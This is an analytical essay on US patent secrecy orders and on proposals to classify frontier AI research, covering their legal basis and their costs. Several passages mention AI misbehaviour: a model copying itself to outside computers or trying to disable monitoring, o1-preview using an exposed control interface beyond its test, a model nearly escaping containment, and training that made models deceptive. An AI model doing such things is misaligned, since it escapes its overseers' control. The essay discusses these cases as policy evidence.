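The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's figures through fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. For fiscal 2025, Hansen reports 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new orders on private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article that its publisher has evidently updated, adds that the government imposed 102 orders and rescinded 30. These secondary figures match the official series, since the 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024, plus 102 and minus 30, equal 6,543. Rehan also credits the 2025 data to Steven Aftergood, who maintains the federation's statistics.

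| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | New, on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The figures for 2017 and 2018 also come from the federation. The total keeps growing because agencies rarely rescind secrecy orders. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, they imposed 674 and rescinded 81.

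Very few patent applicants receive a secrecy order. The patent office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, its director, John Squires (2026), testified in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*. That is roughly one new order for every 4,700 applications, and one order on a private inventor for every 26,000.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government paid for (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The jump in 2024 fits this pattern, since the Navy and Air Force requested 281 of that year's 356 orders, and none applied to a private inventor. The Defense Department's Type 2 orders, which cover classified material, also rose from 8 to more than 90.

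### The 1978 orders on cryptography

In April 1978 the patent office issued secrecy orders on two encryption inventions by people who didn't work for the government. It did so at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a device for encrypting data. Carl Nicolai and several partners in Seattle had invented the "Phasorphone", which scrambled voice calls to prevent eavesdropping.

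Both cases became public controversies. Davida's university protested, and the government lifted the order on his device that June. Nicolai's group complained to the press, and the government lifted its order in October. No court ruled on either order, so neither case set a precedent.

According to Nestor, the NSA's director said in 1979 that a secrecy order would never have come up if the inventor had published the work in a scholarly journal. The Act applied only because the inventor had sought a patent, even though a journal article could have revealed the same technique to the same foreign governments. When the government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, it relied on export controls instead.

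### The argument over private inventors

Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional because they are prior restraints. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government could not stop newspapers from printing even its own classified documents. Nestor asks how it could then silence a private person about an idea it never owned, described in one of roughly half a million patent applications a year.

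It is hard to get a court to rule on whether a secrecy order violates the First Amendment. When the Damnjanovics raised the issue, the Air Force successfully argued that their order had already ended, so the ruling they sought could no longer remedy any injury. An inventor who sues while an order is in force may face the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosing it would endanger national security. Suing before an order is issued is also difficult, because nobody can predict one. In 2007 a man named Farag went to court to demand a secrecy order on his own uranium-enrichment process after the Defense and Energy departments had declined to impose one.

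The judge in Farag's case called the danger from someone reading the application "too remote and generalized" to let him sue. Nestor reads too much into this remark in thinking it casts doubt on all secrecy orders, because the judge was deciding whether Farag personally had a right to sue, not whether a defense agency could reasonably fear disclosure.

Nestor's second complaint is that the Act is partly obsolete. The America Invents Act, which changed the patent system in 2013, gives priority to whoever files first but lets inventors disclose their work up to a year before applying. It also protects inventors who disclose early against some later disclosures by others, which can encourage early publication. Foreign governments may therefore read about an invention before a screener sees the application. However, the law widened a gap that already existed. Inventors had a one-year grace period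 before 2013, and the NSA director's comment shows that officials knew about the gap in 1979. Many inventors also avoid disclosing early, as Nestor acknowledges, because it can prevent them from getting patents in countries with stricter rules.

Nestor does not want to repeal the Act, accepts that some inventions are real threats, and thinks the law as a whole may well be constitutional even if particular orders are not. The best reason to keep the Act is that a patent application explains how to make the invention, so without the power to withhold applications, the government would have to publish a private inventor's instructions for making a weapon. The Act also burdens few people, about 15 private inventors a year by Nestor's count. An inventor who applies without knowing what is on the secret list has hardly agreed to be silenced, though a defender could point out that applying is voluntary.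 The order also restricts the inventor's own speech, not just publication by the government.

Nestor proposes telling inventors more about which subjects are sensitive, letting judges review secrecy orders while the inventions are still secret, and preserving the right to sue after an order ends. Britain released its own 2008 list of sensitive subjects with few redactions, which suggests that the United States could warn inventors without revealing much, although an adversary might still learn something from a detailed list.

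### A cheaper way to train AI

If a private company found a way to train a frontier model for a tenth of the usual cost and applied for a patent, a screener would have about two minutes to recognize the method's importance. A defense agency could argue that publishing the method would help a rival country build military AI more cheaply. The company's loss of its commercial lead should not count as a reason for secrecy, because the Act protects only national security. In 2012 the patent office asked for public comments on whether to withhold patents to protect economic security too, but the Act still doesn't provide for it.

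If a secrecy order followed, the company could probably keep using the method, since the Act punishes disclosure and unlicensed foreign filing but not use. However, the company would need permission to explain the method to new engineers, because secrecy orders typically forbid telling anyone who did not already know of the invention, including the company's own employees. A competitor who had discovered the same method independently and did not know of the order could publish it without committing a crime under the Act.

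The company could avoid all this by keeping the method as a trade secret. Officials would have no application to screen, and the Act gives them no power to demand one. Secrecy also suits a training method because rivals train their models in private, where a patent owner would struggle to detect copying. The company could lose its advantage if someone else worked out the method, but it could publish the method at any time.

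Publishing the method immediately would also be lawful under the Act. The company could still apply for a US patent within a year, though publication would rule out a patent in many other countries. A secrecy order at that stage would protect almost nothing. Even if the company applies first, the Act lets it disclose the method until it learns of an order.

The Act therefore gives the government little control over an AI laboratory that doesn't want patents. A state-run project would more often meet the lower "might be detrimental" test, because the government would usually have a property interest in the work. But classification rules would already bind the project's staff, and a secrecy order would mainly keep the same information from being published through the patent system.

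No secrecy order on an AI invention is publicly known. Rehan writes that AI patents are entering the "suppression pipeline", but the book's website identifies no case. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because an inventor under an order may be unable to describe the invention, and the official statistics sort orders by agency and type, not technology. Patents that appear after an order ends can reveal what was secret, but only years later and in small numbers. The federation lists six for fiscal 2014 and three for 2015. DoD's *Secrecy Orders* makes such orders a category of controlled unclassified information, so the draft law that CBS News described could let the Defense Department refuse requests for its records about them.

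A secrecy order restricts disclosure of an invention, so a company under one could normally still announce that its model had copied itself to outside computers. It could not explain the cause if that meant revealing the secret training method, even though other laboratories might need that information. An order could also cover a safety invention, such as a new way to detect or shut down an escaped model. If a company tried to patent the technique and a defense agency decided that adversaries would learn too much from it, the company would need permission to share it with other laboratories.

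## Proposals to classify AI research

Under existing secrecy laws, a private company that discovers a better way to train AI models can usually decide whether to publish it. Since 2024, several writers have argued that the most advanced AI research needs to be protected like a state secret.

### Who has proposed what

The best known of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Harris and Harris recount that he criticized the company's security in an internal memo, and that OpenAI fired him in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. That June he published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he openly advocates secrecy, arguing that the techniques for building human-level AI will be the country's most important defense secrets and deserve the same protection as the blueprints of a new bomber or nuclear submarine. In *The Project*,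 he presents a national AI project mainly as a forecast, predicting that the government will be running one by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through defense contracts or a joint venture with the leading companies.

Harris and Harris also endorse secrecy. They would vet and continuously monitor everyone on a national project, inspect their phones and laptops, and move the research to new sites far from cities. They published their own report with passages blacked out.

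It is less clear whether the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted AI research to be classified. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes its 2024 call for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" human-level AI. The quoted passage is about speed and doesn't mention anything the program should keep secret. But the commission compared the program to the Manhattan Project, which many readers will associate with secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development.

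*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis of a classification law for AI. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, supervised the work. The institute calls it a starting point for further research. Mark treats the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, whoever conducts it. He mostly analyzes whether such a law would survive in court, but he is not entirely neutral, since he also urges Congress to remove procedural obstacles to it.

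Under Article VIII of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency would "classify" certain AI research as controlled or banned. "Classify" here means sorting research into categories rather than making it secret. The treaty aims to prevent the work, whereas a secrecy law would let approved people continue it in private.

### What would be secret

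Aschenbrenner and the Harrises most want to protect a model's weights and the methods for training it. The weights are a file, so a thief who copies them has the finished model. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Keeping weights secret would hide little about accidents, because an engineer can normally explain how a model failed without disclosing its weights.

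Secrecy about methods would hide much more than secrecy about model weights. Aschenbrenner wants to start protecting methods years before weights, because researchers are already discovering the techniques that later models will use. Methods are also easy to leak. Harris and Harris write that one expert could explain some of them to another in ten minutes and save the listener billions of dollars.

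A law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act would have to define which methods are secret, and Mark doesn't draft a definition. The treaty's list of restricted research suggests how broad a definition could be. It includes any improvement to frontier training methods that makes models more capable or more efficient, AI approaches other than machine learning, and designs for better AI chips. A secrecy rule with that scope would extend to ordinary university computer science and the chip industry. The Atomic Energy Act is also vague in places, but its three subjects all concern nuclear weapons or nuclear materials.

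Several writers want companies to reveal more to the government about what their models can do. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in 2026 that the best AI capabilities are in undisclosed models that only company staff can use, and that companies should disclose such models at any stage of development. Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that some laboratories filter what they tell officials. Classifying capability results could therefore give the government more information while reducing what everyone else learns. Publishing these results also has a drawback, because it shows rivals that a goal is achievable.

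Aschenbrenner's plan for securing the laboratories has no separate rule for safety findings, such as the discovery of a way for models to deceive their testers. Harris and Harris treat controlling an AI system and protecting it from spies as inseparable. This is sensible engineering, because a spy who tampers with a model can defeat its controls, but it gives officials a reason to keep research on control as secret as everything else.

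Nobody in this group proposes hiding the project's existence from Congress. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. He thinks the country probably shouldn't repeat that, and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials. Harris and Harris worry more that local government records and requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal documents, could expose weaknesses in a data center's security.

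### The danger and military value of the research

The case for classification has three premises: the research is dangerous or militarily decisive, secrecy would slow its spread, and the government could keep the secret. If any of them is false, the public would bear the burdens of secrecy for little benefit.

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise with a rough calculation. He estimates that the efficiency of training methods roughly triples each year, which compounds to a gain of 10 to 100 times over two to four years. By contrast, he thinks US export controls on advanced chips raise Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold. If he is right, a government that restricts chips but lets methods leak is protecting the less valuable asset. The 10- to 100-fold figure is an upper limit, though, because it assumes that rivals would discover none of the same improvements themselves.

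According to the America First Policy Institute, the Trump administration issued two policies in June 2026 partly to keep powerful new capabilities, including those for cyber operations, away from adversaries.

However, danger and military value can call for opposite policies. A government that fears losing a race has reason to hide everything useful from its rivals, but if it fears that any country's AI might escape human control, it should want those rivals to know how to prevent that. Harris and Harris base their account of this risk on discussions with 12 current or former researchers at leading laboratories. Typical estimates of the chance of losing control of an AI far smarter than humans ran from 10% to 80%. Twelve people's guesses can't establish the risk, but anyone who believes them should worry about a foreign laboratory that lacks American safety research.

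Aschenbrenner answers that secrecy helps safety by preserving a country's lead. He argues that a country could spend an extra six months making its AI safe if it were one or two years ahead, but not if it were only one or two months ahead. This depends on the project's leaders using the time for safety. They would be under pressure to keep advancing the AI instead, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether they had.

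### How much secrecy would delay rivals

Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, written largely for Energy Department classifiers, suggests from the history of physics that basic discoveries are hard to contain. German chemists reported the fission of uranium in December 1938. By April 1939, groups in New York, France and the Soviet Union had each estimated how many neutrons a fission releases, which showed that a chain reaction was possible. Within two years of the discovery, six countries had begun official or military-backed studies of uranium. Quist thinks that if Germany had kept the finding secret, scientists elsewhere would probably have made the same discovery within months.

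The main counterexample is the graphite measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940. Aschenbrenner uses it as his main historical example, and Quist agrees that withholding it probably helped national security. But the secrecy was so valuable only because German scientists had made a mistake and had nothing to check it against. Secrecy could also leave mistakes uncorrected in AI safety. If an American project found that a common training technique made models deceptive and kept the finding secret, a foreign laboratory might go on using the technique, and the consequences might reach the United States.

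AI research also starts from a more open position than bomb research did after 1940. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that until a few years before he wrote, researchers published almost everything, including the basic design of language models and the rules for how much data to train them on. Leading companies have since stopped publishing their advances, so there are now secrets to protect. Harris and Harris nevertheless advise assuming that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret that American laboratories have today. They also see independent progress in V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On their account, classification could protect only future discoveries, and only until Chinese researchers made them too.

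Rare materials have made nuclear secrets last longer than they otherwise would. Mark observes that the basic physics is public but that few people can get the materials for a bomb. He thinks the barriers in AI are much lower and that more efficient methods will lower them further. For frontier models, this understates the role of computing power. Harris and Harris cite DeepSeek's chief executive, who named US export controls on chips as the company's main constraint. A rival that steals a training method still needs enough chips to train a model with it, while one that steals the weights needs only enough to run the model.

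The second premise is therefore strongest for weights, since a capable laboratory can rediscover a method but not a particular set of weights. Classification would probably keep a method from rivals for months, or longer if the idea is unusually original. That delay might matter a great deal in a close race, but it is a weaker justification for a law that, like the Atomic Energy Act, would keep information secret until someone decided to release it.

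### Whether the government could keep the secret

Classification does not stop hackers, so much of the discussion concerns physical and computer security. RAND, a research organization, has described five levels of protection for AI models. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable state spying organizations, which can have more than 1,000 staff. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), such an organization could attack a project's networks, recruit its employees and tamper with its hardware all at once.

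Aschenbrenner believes that only a government project could meet this standard. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the weights from a private company even after a crash program to protect them, and that only something like a government project could cut the odds below 10%. The government can vet employees intensively, guard data centers and threaten leakers with prison. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's own record is imperfect, and he lists the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government among past espionage successes. Mark adds the case of Jack Teixeira, a National Guard member who pleaded guilty after classified documents about the war in Ukraine appeared in online chat rooms in 2023.

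The smaller number of people involved would make an AI project easier to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers. Aschenbrenner expects a national AI project to have a core team of a few hundred researchers, and thinks that only dozens need the key details of any one breakthrough. He points out that quantitative trading firms protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour. When he wrote, however, thousands of people at AI companies had access to the most important secrets, and they would still know them after a new law passed.

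Classifying AI research could also exclude many leading researchers. By one measure, nearly half of the top AI researchers come originally from China, and AI Frontiers warns that the US government might be unable to complete background checks on many of them. Harris and Harris report that the Chinese government pressures researchers through relatives in China, and suggest expanding a program that lets US national laboratories hire foreigners. The Manhattan Project depended on recent émigrés from Germany, Austria and Italy. Quist thinks it succeeded despite strict compartmentalization partly because most of the world's leading nuclear scientists worked on it. An AI project that turned away much of the field would lose that advantage, and the people it rejected could continue their research elsewhere.

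Private ownership creates a further difficulty, because AI companies have investors and customers, while the government paid for the atomic bomb and had no customers for it. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They suggest that the project might sell some models to repay such investors. But Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to put an AI system online and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. A competitor can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation.

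A government could plausibly protect the weights of a model it never connected to the internet, but it would have a harder time protecting a model it sold or a method that hundreds of researchers knew.

### What secrecy costs

Quist writes that inadequate review may be one of the most damaging results of classifying science. Experts around the world can test a published finding, but only a few people see a classified report, and perhaps none of them has the expertise to find its mistakes. In his example, the British navy chose a system for aiming its guns in 1912 and 1913. Secrecy about the candidates and the selection contributed heavily to the choice of an inferior system, which badly hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland.

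Secrecy also leads scientists to repeat work others have done and keeps ideas from passing between fields. Even General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, conceded that compartmentalizing work might sometimes prevent a scientist from doing his best. Quist cites one estimate that information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project. The Atomic Energy Commission said in 1949 that secrecy was making it harder to recruit scientists, and a 1970 Defense Department report described a similar problem.

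Some wartime scientists concluded that secrecy could be counterproductive. A 1946 report on their work said secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production", because enemy scientists often discovered the same techniques. When the government released its wartime research on microwave electronics and computers that year, the American lead in both fields reportedly grew.

Quist relies heavily on the opinions of scientists, who had their own reasons to prefer openness, and he doesn't measure how much slower classified research is. The Manhattan Project also succeeded under severe secrecy. His evidence about errors is more persuasive than his evidence about speed, because more mistakes survive when fewer qualified people check a result. That matters especially for AI, where a mistake about whether a system is under control could do far more harm than a month's delay.

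Outsiders can learn from an incident at an AI company if the company publishes it, as OpenAI did in a case that Harris and Harris describe. In a hacking test, OpenAI's model o1-preview had to recover a piece of text from a program that failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network without being told to, found a control interface that the testers had accidentally left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. Because OpenAI published the incident, other laboratories could check their own test environments for the same weakness.

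Companies already keep many such findings to themselves. Harris and Harris heard of more cases in private interviews, including a model that got much further toward breaking out of a contained environment than its developers had expected. A classification law should therefore be compared with corporate secrecy rather than with open publication. The law would still be more restrictive. A company can now change its mind and publish, and its researchers can talk to outsiders at the risk of being fired or sued. If officials classified a finding, the company would need their permission to publish it, and a researcher who talked could go to prison.

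*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, predicts that security strong enough to stop a hostile state would greatly slow both safety research and research on making models more capable. If both slowed equally, the project might be delayed without becoming less safe. But safety research would probably slow more, because much of it happens at universities and nonprofits whose staff would have no clearance.

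### Protecting weights and methods but publishing safety findings

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research but thinks the trade is worthwhile. He would rather see American laboratories work at 90% of their normal speed and keep their discoveries than work at full speed and have every discovery stolen. Nevo thinks the burden would fall on fewer people than critics suppose, because most laboratory work doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's weights. This is a good answer for weights but is less convincing for methods, which most researchers need to know to do their jobs.

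One compromise is to keep the weights and training methods secret but publish the safety findings. This would work well for some findings. For example, a project could announce that its model had tried to disable its monitoring software, and describe the warning signs, without explaining how it trained the model.

Other findings are about the training itself. Mark cites a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models sometimes became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. Other developers would have learned almost nothing about what to avoid from a warning that left out the training method. The drafters of the first atomic energy bill had the same trouble separating basic science from technical secrets.

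A project could circulate findings of this kind among a limited group of outside researchers and publish them later, as the physicists arranged to do with sensitive papers in 1940. This would restore some of the peer review that Quist considers essential. The group would have to include people with no stake in the project's success, and every member would need a clearance if the findings were classified.

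Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checks inside the project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or block the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, and technical staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously. These checks could catch mistakes that a hurried manager would miss, but other laboratories would benefit only if someone had the authority to share the resulting warnings outside the project.

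Time limits could also reduce the drawbacks of classification. Aschenbrenner expects that developers will still be able to openly release models that are a couple of years behind the best, and that companies will pursue civilian uses after the most dangerous period has passed. If the secrets lose their value that quickly, the ordinary classification period of up to ten years is far too long. A law written for AI could require officials to justify each year why a method should stay secret, and to release safety findings sooner unless they could identify the harm that publication would do.

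## Whether the US government could lawfully classify privately done AI research

Congress has made nuclear information secret by law, but it has not done the same for AI research. A government that wanted to silence private researchers would therefore start with its existing powers. The easiest of these to defend in court depends on the researchers' consent. A new law covering people with no connection to the government would be the hardest measure to defend, because the First Amendment forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech.

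### Agreements to submit work for review

People who take jobs with access to US secrets often agree to let the government review what they write before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, broke such an agreement when he published a book about the fall of Saigon without showing it to the agency. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all the book's proceeds. The book contained only unclassified information, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Snepp v. United States*, so Snepp lost the money because he skipped the review.

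The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Snepp v. United States* says the decision established that these agreements are constitutional, while the Encyclopedia.com article criticizes the justices for not directly addressing the First Amendment issues. Both descriptions are fair, since the justices rejected Snepp's constitutional argument in a footnote.

Prepublication review now restricts the speech of millions of people, according to Just Security's *Prepublication Review and the Quicksand Foundation of Snepp*. The Knight Institute calls *Snepp* "a glaring anomaly" in free-speech law. It and the American Civil Liberties Union asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the decision, but the Court declined in 2022.

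A state-run AI project could use such agreements from its first day. Engineers at agencies and contractors alike would sign them when they received clearances. They might then have to submit a paper on AI safety for review even if they were sure it contained no secrets. Snepp had already left the CIA when he published, so quitting would not end the duty to submit.

A secrecy agreement can still be too broad for courts to enforce in full. The Knight Institute's *Constitutionality of Regulations Requiring Prepublication Clearance of Books by Former Iranian Hostages* reproduces a government legal opinion, which concluded that, under *Snepp*, courts would refuse to enforce one agency's broad clearance rules in many situations. An agreement also binds only the person who signs it, so an uncleared colleague who had the same idea independently could publish it.

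### Conditions on research funding

The government could also make secrecy a condition of research funding, but presidential policy has limited this since 1985. National Security Decision Directive 189, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), says the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control over such work at a federally funded university or laboratory, the funding agency is supposed to classify it rather than impose a lesser restriction.

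Before awarding a research grant or contract, agencies must decide whether to classify the work, and they must review existing awards periodically. An agency could therefore try to classify a university team's AI research after the work has begun. It would still have to meet the conditions of the executive order on classification, including government ownership or control of the information.

Officials have not always followed the directive. Aftergood (2008) reported in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* that the Defense Department had told its agencies to stop putting security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, after concerns that these had increased since September 11, 2001. The department issued nearly identical guidance in 2010, and the Federation of American Scientists could not tell what had prompted it.

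The directive also allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes". A contemporary article, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. AI companies gain little from the directive because its definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development. It would protect a professor studying training methods with a federal grant, but not a company doing the same work in private.

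The executive order on classification also protects basic science from being classified if it has no clear link to national security. A theorem about how neural networks learn might qualify, but a cheaper way to train frontier models is at least partly applied research, and an official could easily connect it to military AI. A president could revoke both the directive and the order.

### Export controls

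Export controls can reach research that the government neither paid for nor requested, even when it is shared only inside the United States. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) describes rules under which a company "exported" software by releasing it to a foreign national in the country, even in conversation. Today's regulations keep this principle and call such a release a "deemed export." If the government put AI training methods on the control list, a company might need a license before explaining an unpublished method to a Chinese engineer in its California office.

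Export regulations have usually exempted published information and the results of fundamental research. COGR, an association of research universities, described Directive 189 itself as excluding university-based fundamental research from export controls (COGR 2001). That overstates the directive, which doesn't mention export controls and allows restrictions that statutes provide for. The protection comes mainly from the export regulations, which officials can change.

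In the 1990s, export controls restricted the publication of encryption software. The usual exemptions did not apply, and posting the source code online could count as an export if foreigners could download it. Without a special rule like this, a company that keeps its training method private must control which employees learn it, but can normally escape the controls by publishing the method for everyone. To prevent publication, the government would have to require a license to publish, as it did in the rules that led to the encryption lawsuits.

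### Emergency powers and the need for Congress

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. A president might use it to stop an AI company from selling a model to a foreign government. The Act is poorly suited to stopping an American company from publishing its own research, and Congress exempted most publications and other "informational materials."

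The Defense Production Act is not much better suited to classifying private research. Its main powers let the president make companies put government orders ahead of private ones, punish people for hoarding scarce materials, and compel companies to supply information. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, review these powers and conclude that Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defense, and that it would probably not support an order classifying research. President Joe Biden relied on the act for parts of a 2023 order on AI, but nobody had challenged that order in court by the time the government rescinded it. A power to collect information justifies making a company report a training run much more easily than it justifies forbidding the company to publish what it learned.

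Courts would also be wary of stretching an old statute to cover AI. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a climate rule that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to broad regulation of AI, an industry that attracted more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024. The Court also ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to an agency's view of its own powers.

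The government could argue that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security, but *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) weakens that argument. The Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not allow President Donald Trump to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and applied even though tariffs affect foreign affairs.

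Only two other justices joined that part of Roberts's opinion. Three more thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case, and three dissented, so the Court has not settled how the doctrine applies in emergencies. Courts might also be more sympathetic to a secrecy order, because tariffs involve Congress's own power to tax. But six justices refused to find a sweeping power in the words "regulate" and "importation", and a statute that never mentions scientific research would be weak authority for classifying it.

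The lack of a statute would also hurt the government in a free-speech case. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Byron White rejected the claim that the executive and the courts had inherent power to restrain the press so broadly, "at least in the absence of legislation by Congress". The government had such a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, in the *Progressive* case.

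### The test for stopping a publication

Even under a clear statute, a court order forbidding publication would be a prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said the chief purpose of the free-press guarantee is to prevent such restraints. The Court said there could be a few exceptions, including the one for troopships that the *Progressive* judge relied on.

The usual test is whether publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. It comes from a separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case by Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice White. Mark and Scher attribute the words to the Court's short unsigned opinion, but that opinion said only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Stewart's test carries weight because the six-justice majority included him and White, but a later Court could adopt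 a looser one without overruling the decision.

Suppose a private company wanted to publish a paper on how to train a frontier model for a tenth of the usual cost. The government could easily show that any damage would be irreparable, since nobody can withdraw a method that rivals have read. It would have much more trouble showing that the damage would be "direct" and "immediate". An enemy who learns a troopship's sailing date can attack the ship that day, but a rival who read the paper would still need the chips and months to train a model, and would then have to decide to use it for harm. To show that damage would "surely" follow, officials would also have to rule out that rivals would soon find the method themselves.

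The *Progressive* judge accepted a similarly long chain of events, since a country with the hydrogen bomb article would still have needed a large industry to build the weapon. But the hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that they thought a court would want hard evidence of comparable destruction from AI, and they found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. Evidence that AI had caused a disaster would help the government, but the government would still have to connect the danger to the particular method in the paper.

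The government would usually find it much harder to suppress a company's account of its own accident than working instructions for disabling the controls on a military AI system already in use, because a reader could act on the instructions at once. If the company had found that a popular training technique made models deceive their testers, the government would have to show that the warning itself would cause the damage, even though other developers could use it to prevent harm.

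White saw another problem with deciding such cases in secret. If the government won, the ruling would give other courts little guidance because the opinion could not include the disputed material. AI researchers also could not learn from the ruling which methods were too dangerous to publish.

The government could also wait until after publication and prosecute. Mark and Scher defend limits on releasing AI models by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations. The government did not have to prove that those organizations were planning an imminent attack on the United States. The case would help the government less against someone who published a paper, because the ban covered work with particular organizations and left people free to speak independently.

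### Code, algorithms and model weights

A scientific paper in English is plainly speech. AI researchers often publish computer code, and sometimes a model's weights, with their papers. It is less clear how far the First Amendment covers the code and weights.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. People write, discuss and improve the algorithms, usually in programming languages that other people can read. Weights control what a machine does, and even experts cannot read ideas in them. Rozenshtein (2024) reaches the same conclusion about weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. So do Trevino and Nikolich (2026) in *Securing the Weights*, where they regard sharing weights as conduct.

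The encryption cases provide the main support for protecting algorithms. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials said he needed a license for his paper, his source code and his English instructions for programming a computer to use the method. After he sued, they conceded that the paper was unrestricted but still claimed control over the code and the instructions. Under similar rules for AI, a company might be free to publish the theory behind its training method but need a license to publish step-by-step directions.

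The trial judge ruled for Bernstein. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the judge found that the rules restrained scholars' most common activities, including teaching, publishing and speaking at conferences, when these involved cryptographic code. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It held the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and no court could review a refusal.

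The panel stressed that its holding was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. But it added that government efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from encryption products, would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". The dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but they never decided it. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his work. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, even within the Ninth Circuit, though other judges still cite its reasoning.

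Mark and Scher also read too much into what the panel said about object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They compare weights to object code and say the panel refused to protect it, but the panel expressed no opinion because neither side had given it evidence about whether people use object code to communicate. Mark and Scher may still be right about weights, but the case gives their conclusion little support.

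Rulings from two other appeals courts still stand, and the Third Circuit reviewed both in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which allows a rule aimed at something other than speech to burden speech if the rule serves an important government interest. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that both source and object code can be speech between programmers, but it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the law was aimed at what the program did.

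In a case about files for printing plastic guns, the Third Circuit held that anyone claiming First Amendment protection for code must show that the particular use of it communicates ideas, and that purely functional code is not protected. The Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls this a new test and a new obstacle. In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026), the company that published the files, asked the Supreme Court to resolve what it described as a split among the appeals courts.

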